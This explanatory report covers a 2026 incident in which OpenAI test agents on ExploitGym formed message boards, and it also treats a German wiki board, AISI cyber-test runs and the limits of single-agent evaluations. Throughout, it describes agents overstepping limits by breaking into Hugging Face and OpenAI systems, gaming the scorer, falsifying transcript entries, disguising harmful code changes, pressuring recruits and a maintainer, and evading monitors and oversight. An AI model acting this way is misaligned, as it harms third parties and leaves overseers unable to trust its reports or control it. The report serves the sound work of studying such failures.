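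Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Difficulty may not be the only reason. An agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task keeps running and has more time to find other agents. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they could work.

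### Two months of warnings

Agents at OpenAI had been leaving notes for one another since at least 12 May, when one asked for a missing file during training. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using these notes as a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet. On 27 June, security staff traced an alert to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and using a message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

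Heavy activity by agents then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response had not understood that agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

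Erasing the board had little lasting effect. Agents were exchanging messages again by the afternoon of 8 July, less than a day after the start of the earliest runs that METR examined.

### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task decided that the task was impossible and posted a short request for ideas where other agents might see it. The request was the first message on a board where, three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Another board had appeared some hours before the request, but this one became the main meeting place.

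Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had got the flag, so they spent most of their joint work over the next two days on fooling that check.

On the morning of 9 July, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and let it take over. The new agent became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. They covered three broad approaches: replacing the programs that agents had to attack with easier ones, falsifying the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the grading. METR estimates it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, directly or through others.

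Even so, the agents mostly exchanged information and seldom organised one another's work. METR sorted the week's messages by their opening words and found about 67,000 with a recognisable purpose, excluding files and automatic logs. Of these, 56% shared information or ideas, 29% asked for something, 10% reported results, and only 6% gave or claimed tasks, called for a pause or otherwise coordinated work.

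The agents soon developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a project, use HOLD to ask others to wait, and use VETO to block a proposal. When the owner of one project went silent, another agent looked up how long agents had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and then did the job. The owner later returned and thanked it. But a different agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before taking a riskier step, and some agents ignored requests to pause.

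After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several agents began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the work on the scorer. The agents hoped the platform held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how the grading worked. On 10 July, one agent gained access to Hugging Face accounts, and early the next morning it found a way to read private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack, and a different agent, JAN183411, had become one of the leading coordinators.

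About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained access to a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

The attack faded on 12 July. At about 01:30, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped. The loss of the coordinators may explain why the attack faded, but so may the loss of many other agents or the fact that the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

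KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. In the meantime, some agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it announced its role two days later.

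### A shared mistake about the scorer

The agents tried to fool the scorer because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had used the intended weakness. The research paper on ExploitGym, which they had read, describes such a check, and their instructions warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. The attack could not improve the agents' scores, because they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out on 8 July.

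The belief also affected how the agents treated one another. Agents that had seen a worked-out flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find the flag in their transcripts and fail them. Some warned newcomers not to look at it. A poisoned agent thought it had little left to lose, which made it a natural choice for dangerous experiments.

The mistake was hard to correct because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it could not then tell the others how the scoring worked. Agreement among hundreds of agents added little evidence for the claim because they had read the same paper, nearly all ran on the same model, and they repeated the claim to one another.

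### Giving up a task for the group

One agent, known as 49903, found a partial solution. An agent about to submit could leave behind a program that would send the board information about the scorer. Only the other agents would benefit, and a malfunction could make the sender fail its own task. Several agents near the end of their budgets did it anyway. 49903 itself removed its program minutes before submitting. It had estimated that a more ambitious version had a less than 5% chance of helping and perhaps a more than 20% chance of ruining its run.

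The coordinator then appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments. One recruiter reminded a reluctant agent of an earlier promise and told it that it had no score to lose because it was poisoned, and that the result "saves hundreds". The agent appears to have given in, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

Agents with more to lose could also be persuaded. One still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but after others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently. Its transcript ends immediately afterwards, and the others warned against repeating the test.

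The recruiters behaved strategically towards other agents. They looked for agents that had little to lose and adapted their arguments to each one's goals. Some agents also thought about how the group would affect outsiders. One considered keeping a method to itself for a while, because the service might block it if many others used it.

METR noticed no free-riding, whereas o1 and similar models left others to contribute in public goods games. The comparison is loose because METR did not measure each agent's contribution, and an agent that believes it has already failed loses little by helping. To test whether the agents were generous or thought they had nothing to lose, an experimenter could truthfully tell half of them that any correct flag will count. If that half stopped volunteering, the belief that they were poisoned would explain most of the sacrifices.

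### Who joined and who refused

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. The share was lower among all agents that ever used the board, at about 58%, presumably in part because many had stopped running by then.

Neither figure describes agents in general. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then no more than 6% of the agents in the test used the board and no more than 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. The 90% figure comes from agents that had already chosen to spend hours in a group devoted to cheating, so it is weak evidence of what the other agents would have done if they had found the board.

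The agents that joined the attack often knew that they were going beyond their task. The investigators searched 10 to 30 transcripts for remarks showing this and found many. They saw no agent conclude that the attack was a legitimate part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents seem to have set aside such doubts because they hoped to learn about the scorer and were generally ready to help other agents.

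Some agents refused to join the attack. One recognised malicious activity and decided to stay away, and another called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Neither report gives the number of refusals, so it is unclear how many of the agents that didn't join objected to the attack and how many were busy with something else. Some refusals were partial. For example, one agent kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

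In the clearest case of a veto, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but suspected this might be manipulative and asked the group to consent or object. Another agent objected, and the first one dropped the idea. The objector's name differs only by a capital letter from that of the agent that first got into Hugging Face, so the same agent may have been willing to break into a company's systems but not to mislead a person by email.

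An agent could also set aside its doubts when another agent gave approval. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the other agent had no more authority than it did.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person, and none did so. One thought that reporting was not its task, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. The agents in Anthropic's code-migration experiment often asked for human help, but they wanted a person to settle a conflict between them, whereas OpenAI's agents would have been reporting their own group.

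### What the agents hid

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that an agent had falsified. In one, a command that should have returned REAL returned SPOOFTEST. All the cases METR found were small trials of this kind and easy to recognise. The true number could be higher, because a more careful forgery would be harder to find. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%.

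Whenever agents explained why they wanted to do this, they said the target was the automatic scorer, never people. They also left their written reasoning unaltered, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read it. This is consistent with agents trying to pass a particular check, with no broader plan to deceive OpenAI.

The agents behaved less innocently outside the transcripts. They often reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks at both companies. Some submitted harmful changes to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions, which a person might well have read. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents reasoned about avoiding detection by people. Whoever the agent wanted to fool, a false record can still mislead a person who relies on it, which is a problem for any test that depends on transcripts.

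### How the investigators worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to find out who had written 15 messages about the attack, but could trace only three to an agent in that set. A larger OpenAI check suggested that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

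For the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. It had selected them with a simple search for agents that used the board. The investigators repeated their check with 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the last visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the published account would have left out some of the most important behaviour.

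The investigators had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They could read what its agents had written but could not rerun them under different conditions to test, for example, whether they would still have attacked Hugging Face if they had known how the scorer worked.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent disguised a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

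METR did not catch the model lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Greenblatt half-jokingly calling the exercise a "slop-vestigation".

This weakness affects findings about the agents' motives, and claims that something almost never happened, more than it affects the number of messages and the identity of most authors. The former depend much more on the model's judgement, while the latter come from searches that another researcher could repeat. Researchers could check the model's judgement by giving a random sample of the transcripts to human readers and to a model from another developer, then comparing their answers.

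### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI's account covers a longer period than METR's and includes more about training and security. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve.

OpenAI's technical report mainly describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that most already had the answers and wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. Axios quotes Cotra comparing the agents to students who steal an answer key and then try to replace the surveillance footage. OpenAI acknowledges in its shorter summary that agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, which partly supports METR's conclusion. The difference matters for prevention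 because better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

The accounts also seem to conflict over the false records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed reached the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guesses that a grader reading transcripts would have used records like these. OpenAI may have meant different logs, but its report doesn't explain the discrepancy. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the point either.

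OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on this test, and OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the result is a poor guide to how well the system would detect unfamiliar misconduct.

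Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. METR describes the instructions in general terms. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't tell how much the prompt encouraged the agents to keep trying no matter what.

### How independent the investigation was

METR took no payment for the work, and its staff saw transcripts that OpenAI said it had not redacted. But OpenAI had a great deal of control over the conditions. It chose the dates, supplied the data and provided about $400,000 worth of free access to the model that read the transcripts. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version included more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30, and METR paraphrased others.

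METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also discloses a conflict of interest, because its work depends on good relations with AI companies and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. METR acknowledges that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stands by its findings.

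The limits on METR's scope seem more serious than the redactions. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. Forlini and Axios both point out how narrow this was. The period excluded the notes agents had exchanged in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent another incident.

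As a result, the investigation is much more independent on what the agents did than on what OpenAI did. The published findings include details OpenAI had little reason to advertise, such as the false records and the participation of nearly all established agents. This is evidence that the company didn't simply censor whatever it disliked. But the public still relies mainly on OpenAI to explain why it failed to stop the agents earlier.

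### Changes at OpenAI and state investigations

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym, shut down the main model and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

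State governments have begun to ask questions that METR could not. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI about its oversight and safeguards. Unlike an invited investigator, a state can go to court if a company refuses. Fifteen states also jointly demanded more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Iowa Attorney General says the coalition believes that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe poses an imminent risk of substantial harm to the member states.

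Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported in September, citing Politico, that Bonta had opened an investigation. A year earlier, he had cleared OpenAI's restructuring after the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments.

OpenAI calls the combination of causes rare and unexpected, but accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. The messages its staff saw in May and June are therefore likely to matter more to the states' investigations than anything the agents did after 8 July.

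## Other cases of unsanctioned cooperation and the explanations offered

OpenAI said a rare combination of causes led to the Hugging Face attack. But its agents had also gathered on a public website that spring, and in late July, agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 cooperated across separate test runs.

### A message board on a German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. In May 2026, AI agents began filling it with posts. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Nightingale Collective, a group of AI safety researchers, discovered the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity, and published its findings on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

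Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives a total of 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 names over six weeks. Other news reports give somewhat lower totals and a period of about two months.

The agents were taking a timed test and should have worked alone. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, by noze, describes how they instead chose the wiki as a meeting place and swapped answers there. They wrote programs to track when agents were being switched off, and posted guidance for later agents. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, report that the agents also discussed how to hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, agents created backup pages and told one another where to find them.

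Agents also met on websites other than the wiki. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported agent activity on 12 of them, some of it from before or after the period Nightingale had covered. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more such sites. Unlike the agents in the July attack, these agents had permission to use the web, so they did not need to break out of a sandbox to reach one another.

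### What posts can show without the reasoning behind them

Public posts show what agents told one another and when, but not whether an agent used the answers it was given or why it came to the wiki. An agent that read the page and decided not to cheat would have left no trace. In the July case, METR could read refusals in the agents' written reasoning, but the Nightingale researchers had only the posts.

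Even the number of agents is uncertain, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. Taken at face value, the figures give about five posts per name, compared with nearly 60 messages and files per agent on the July board. That would fit agents that took part only briefly during a short test, or agents that kept changing their names.

As on Moltbook, anyone could have posted under a name such as "OpenAIResearcher", so the researchers relied on circumstantial evidence. About half the names suggested a link to OpenAI, much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and the posts stopped abruptly after visits that seemed to come from OpenAI. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

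It is less clear what the agents were doing there. Ars Technica says the task was probably a test of hacking ability, while Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, calls it a web research benchmark. One backup page has construction wages in its name, which fits Willison's description better. According to noze, the researchers don't know whether the agents were being trained or tested. Training would have rewarded successful cheating and so made later agents more likely to cheat.

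### OpenAI's response

Before Nightingale's report appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Seetharaman and Satter that the company could not comment on findings it had not seen. The spokesperson also denied that OpenAI's legal team had discouraged an investigation. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that, a day after Nightingale's report was published, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards and said such incidents needed more transparency.

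OpenAI did not say when it learned of the posts. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had known for weeks. If so, OpenAI may have known about the wiki when it published its account of the July attack on 26 August. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. The date could show more about what OpenAI knew, since EU rules set a reporting deadline of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe.

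OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". The public learned of the wiki case from outsiders, which supports his point about voluntary disclosure.

### Mythos 5 agents that left accounts for others

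The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, across seven models, in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

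Agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 runs, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and nine of the 43 with Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but a human reviewer refused.

One agent also posted public messages on the code-sharing platform GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent published its own login details for this purpose.

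AISI's evidence is more complete than the wiki posts because AISI reviewed all 122 runs and so knows how many agents did not behave this way. Still, the ten runs are not independent cases, because some agents built on what others had left behind, and AISI attributes most of the activity to one agent. It is also unclear what the agents believed. The agent that targeted the software project reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but seems to have concluded that the project's developers were part of the test.

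### Five explanations

Anderson groups the July attack and the AISI case with a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In that campaign, hackers had Claude break an attack into harmless-looking tasks for other Claude agents. The hackers arranged that cooperation, so the campaign can't explain why agents cooperate when nobody has asked them to.

For the other cases, researchers have proposed five explanations. Each suggests a change that should weaken the cooperation if the explanation is right.

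| Explanation | Main proponents | Change that should make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks and reward-seeking | OpenAI, METR, AISI | Give agents solvable tasks, or full credit for reporting a broken one |
| Training to work in teams | OpenAI | Train a version of the model without team tasks |
| Persuasion by peers | OpenAI, Anderson | Pass on the same technical information without the encouragement |
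| Shared dispositions of identical models | Anderson | Mix in models from other developers |
| Selection of agents already trying to cheat | Anderson | Show the message board to agents chosen at random |

The explanations can all be partly true. For example, reward-seeking might lead an agent to look for help, and team training might make it quick to trust the help it finds.

**Impossible tasks and reward-seeking.** If this explanation is right, agents should look for one another mainly when they are stuck. The July agents did, and in several of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. The wiki agents traded answers, so at least some of their questions probably had answers. An impossible task makes cooperation more likely but doesn't seem necessary for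 it.

A strong drive for reward explains more, since in all three cases the agents were trying to complete a test. OpenAI has some direct evidence for it. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this. In another example, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward.

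That drive also depends on the setting. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The same model may therefore behave much better in the ordinary product than in a bare test.

OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, where they delegate work and talk to one another. It found rare cases in which agents without tools for this set up their own channels during training, and believes that they had generalised from the team tasks. The contact often began by accident, when one agent left a note, usually as a reminder to itself, and another noticed it and realised that they could communicate. The most serious forms of this unsanctioned communication became more common as training went on.

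Team training would help explain why one July agent treated another's "GO" as authorisation. The rising rate is weaker evidence for it, because cheating also increased during training. Even without team tasks, agents might have learned to cooperate because it helped them get rewards. Anderson would find that more worrying than an effect of team training. A developer can change how it trains teams, but almost any demanding training could teach agents that help is useful.

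Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains agents to work in teams in a similar way, but has no confirmation. If Mythos 5 had no such training, its agents' cooperation would show that agents can learn to cooperate without being trained on team tasks.

One proposed explanation is that agents persuade one another to misbehave. If so, an agent should behave worse after reading its peers' messages than it would have otherwise. Anderson points to agents in July that justified continuing the attack by saying that their peers were doing it. However, the messages also contained working exploits, so an agent that joined after reading them may have been persuaded to attack or may only have learned how.

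Some agents resisted, which shows that peer influence has limits. One wrote that the attack was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not take part. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson, however, whose article appeared on the same day, knew of no agent that had tried to stop the group.

**Shared dispositions.** Identical agents may behave the same way without any persuasion, as Anthropic's agents did when they chose the same branch name. noze describes the wiki as a focal point, an option that people choose independently because each expects the others to choose it. Copies of one model should be good at finding focal points, because what seems obvious to one is likely to seem obvious to the rest.

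But a nearly abandoned German wiki is not an obvious choice. Willison guesses that training taught later agents where to go. Another possibility is that agents tried many websites, and the busiest attracted newcomers because it had the most answers. Something similar happened in July, when the earliest message board never caught on and a later one did.

Anderson adds that a shared environment could trigger the same misconduct in many agents at once. If a page in a company's codebase caused it, every agent that read the page might misbehave, even if the agents had never communicated. An investigator who looked only at the timing could mistake this for an idea spreading from agent to agent.

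Models from two companies were involved, so a quirk of a single model cannot explain all the cases. But almost all the agents in the July attack ran on one model, and so did nearly all those that misbehaved at AISI. It is unknown whether a group with a thorough mix of models would cooperate as readily.

**Selection.** Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the July message board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. This is consistent with METR's account, in which agents noticed one another's activity while looking for a way to cheat through a shared service.

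Selection can make persuasion look much stronger than it is. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 agents are looking for a way to cheat, and only they find the board. If 900 of them would take any promising opportunity to cheat, 90% of the board's users will join an attack even if no message changes any agent's mind. The same effect could explain why so few July agents considered reporting the others. Nobody outside OpenAI can correct for it on the wiki, because they don't know how many agents took the test and never posted.

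But selection doesn't explain why some agents were looking for a way to cheat in the first place, or why the agent that had hesitated to harm real infrastructure went ahead once another agent told it to.

### Experiments on how ideas spread

Anderson cites two experimental papers from 2026 that differ on how easily operators could stop harmful ideas from spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied misaligned ideas and behaviour that pass between agents, and found the risk easy to reduce at present. Weckbecker and colleagues studied how a tendency can spread through subliminal associations without being stated. Anderson expects such associations to be much harder to filter or detect.

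The findings are compatible, because a filter can look for an idea that agents state openly but has nothing obvious to look for when the text seems harmless. Anderson also suspects that the first result reflects how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. Researchers have to choose which ideas to plant, and may not choose the ones that would spread in a real group.

The July agents wrote openly about their methods and reasons, so their messages are the kind that should be easier to stop. This doesn't help an operator that doesn't know the channel exists. Filtering agents' messages would not have helped on the wiki unless OpenAI had also been watching what its agents posted there.

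Messages can also carry an instruction to pass them on. Lee and Tiwari studied such self-perpetuating instructions in 2024, well before these incidents. Many agents read and forward messages as part of their ordinary work, so it is hard to stop these instructions from spreading without making the agents less useful.

### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the individual agents that formed them. The argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how such groups could indirectly raise the risk of an AI takeover. Its three parts cover how groups form, which ones survive and how their goals change.

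The first part is that ambitious goals take more resources, so agents pursuing them are more likely to need help. As agents become more capable, they will manage modest goals alone, and those still seeking help will tend to be the most ambitious. The July agents did look for others after getting stuck, but they were stuck on impossible tasks, which greater capability would not make solvable. As long as developers' tests contain broken tasks, very capable agents with narrow goals will keep getting stuck too.

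The second part is that shutting groups down favours those that are persistent and hard to detect. OpenAI erased its agents' first message board and the board came back, much as the wiki agents made backup pages when the moderator deleted theirs. Anderson infers that the surviving groups will also be more ambitious. This is doubtful, because an agent can persistently pursue a very narrow goal. The July board is also a poor example of survival. OpenAI launched new agents after erasing the old board, so its return shows that the new agents had the same tendency, not that the most persistent members of the old group had survived.

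Selection can work over time only if something carries over from one group to the next, which could happen through notes on a website or through training. Anderson expects descriptions of the July attack to end up in future models' training text, and points out that some OpenAI models had contact with the group during their own training. Anderson thinks one incident would probably have little effect, but a series of them could make each generation of models more inclined to form such groups. Rewarding agents that cooperate to cheat seems a more direct danger than letting models read about it.

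The third part, which Anderson considers more speculative, is that goals drift within a group. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, ambitious goals will spread further because they give agents more reason to recruit others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, has a related worry that agents with their own means of communication will find it easier to develop misaligned goals.

So far the evidence mostly counts against drift. The July group worked for five days on passing its test and, as Anderson acknowledges, never adopted a grander aim. The wiki was active for longer, and the published accounts of its posts also describe agents concerned with tests and with keeping their channel open. Neither case tests the idea well, because five days is a short time and the wiki agents could pass on a new goal only by writing it down for later agents.

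The agents' methods became more ambitious in July. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. One wrote, "We've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Agents later also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. They may still have wanted only a passing score, but a narrow aim does not limit the damage if agents will break into other people's systems to achieve it.

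Anderson says it is unclear whether ambitious goals would spread more readily than narrow ones if agents tried equally often to spread both. Researchers could test this in a sealed environment by giving some agents a narrow goal and others an ambitious one, making each send the same number of messages, and counting how many other agents adopt each goal. If both goals spread equally well, drift toward ambitious goals would depend on ambitious agents making more attempts to recruit others, and operators could slow it by limiting how many others an agent can contact.

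## Why tests of a single system do not settle how it behaves among others

Before releasing a model, developers seldom check how it behaves in a group. They mostly run single-agent evaluations, in which one AI system works on a task with no other adaptive agents present. These results are a poor guide to how the model will behave among other agents, for five separate reasons.

### The score depends on the co-players

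In a strategic task, a score measures an agent and its co-players together. For example, an agent that always defects and one that always cooperates could be compared over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of sellers A and B, against two sets of co-players. One set always cooperates, while the other cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's last move.

| Co-player | Constant defector scores | Constant cooperator scores |
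|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 |
| Copies the last move | 14 | 30 |

Against a copier, the defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. So the defector looks much better in one test and much worse in the other, although neither agent has changed.

Averaging over both kinds of co-player doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the mix the tester chooses. If a share p of the co-players are copiers, the defector averages 50 − 36p points, so it outscores the cooperator when p is below about 56% and scores lower when p is above that. The cooperator's steady 30 points are also misleading, because it would earn nothing against a constant defector, which neither test includes.

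How well a language model does also depends on which models it interacts with. o1 outscored GPT-4o in the experiments with mixed groups, but groups made up only of o1 earned far less than groups made up only of GPT-4o.

### Safe members can form an unsafe group

Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, writes in *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Spera's theorem proves this for capabilities, and Shen and colleagues found that teams could behave less ethically than single agents running the same model.

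Refusal tests measure whether a model turns down a harmful request, but an attacker can split the request into harmless-looking parts for different agents, as in the November 2025 hacking case. Each agent can then pass the test and still contribute to the attack. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors fail against such attacks if they check each agent's run separately, and knows of no current monitoring protocol that works differently.

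The reliability of agents tested alone doesn't simply carry over to a group either. Operators often add a second agent to check the first, and may estimate the benefit by multiplying the two failure rates. That calculation assumes the agents fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this assumption in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, using 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another and a fixed program scored both. When both agents ran on the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did.

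Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of missions. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1%. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail on about 9.5%, so the second agent would offer almost no protection. The same overlap helps when a mission needs both agents to succeed, which would happen about 89% of the time, compared with 81% if their failures were independent.

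In a handoff, an error by the first agent may also cause the second to fail, so shared blind spots may not explain the whole 90%. But replacing the second agent with a different model significantly reduced the overlap, which suggests that sharing a model matters. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference. Each agent's own failure rate would be the same whether or not their failures overlapped, so an operator has to run the agents together to measure the overlap.

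### Many runs can carry little information

Testers usually run an agent many times and report how often it misbehaves. The more runs, the more precise the rate, provided the runs are independent. If every pair of runs has correlation r, the variance of the average is

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of runs and σ² is the variance of a single run. The first factor is the usual variance for independent runs. The second appears because each run varies together with the n − 1 others. The runs therefore carry as much information as

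n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 1,200 runs and a correlation of just 0.05, that is 1,200 ÷ 60.95, or about 20. Running more copies hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is also 20.

Whether runs count as correlated depends on what the tester wants to know. Repeated runs with one prompt can be independent evidence about how a model responds to that prompt, but they are much weaker evidence about how it responds to prompts in general. For example, when an evaluator could look, Claude Opus 5's answer to the offer of an unfair private channel depended entirely on which of five prompt versions it saw. The correlation within each version was 1, so however many times the researchers repeated the runs, they amount to only five observations as evidence about other wordings.

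Correlation can be much higher when agents influence one another. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Eventually 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

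If the 100 agents had been independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the cheating rate would run from about 9% to 22%. With a correlation of 0.05 between agents, they would provide only as much information as about 17 independent agents, and the interval would run from 4% to 37%. The 0.05 is only an illustration, because nobody can estimate the correlation from a single group. If the first agent had missed the exploit, the rate might have been close to zero. The experiment is good evidence that cheating can spread quickly through a group of Gemini agents, but the 14% rate is little help in predicting what the next group would do.

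### Agents under test can reach one another

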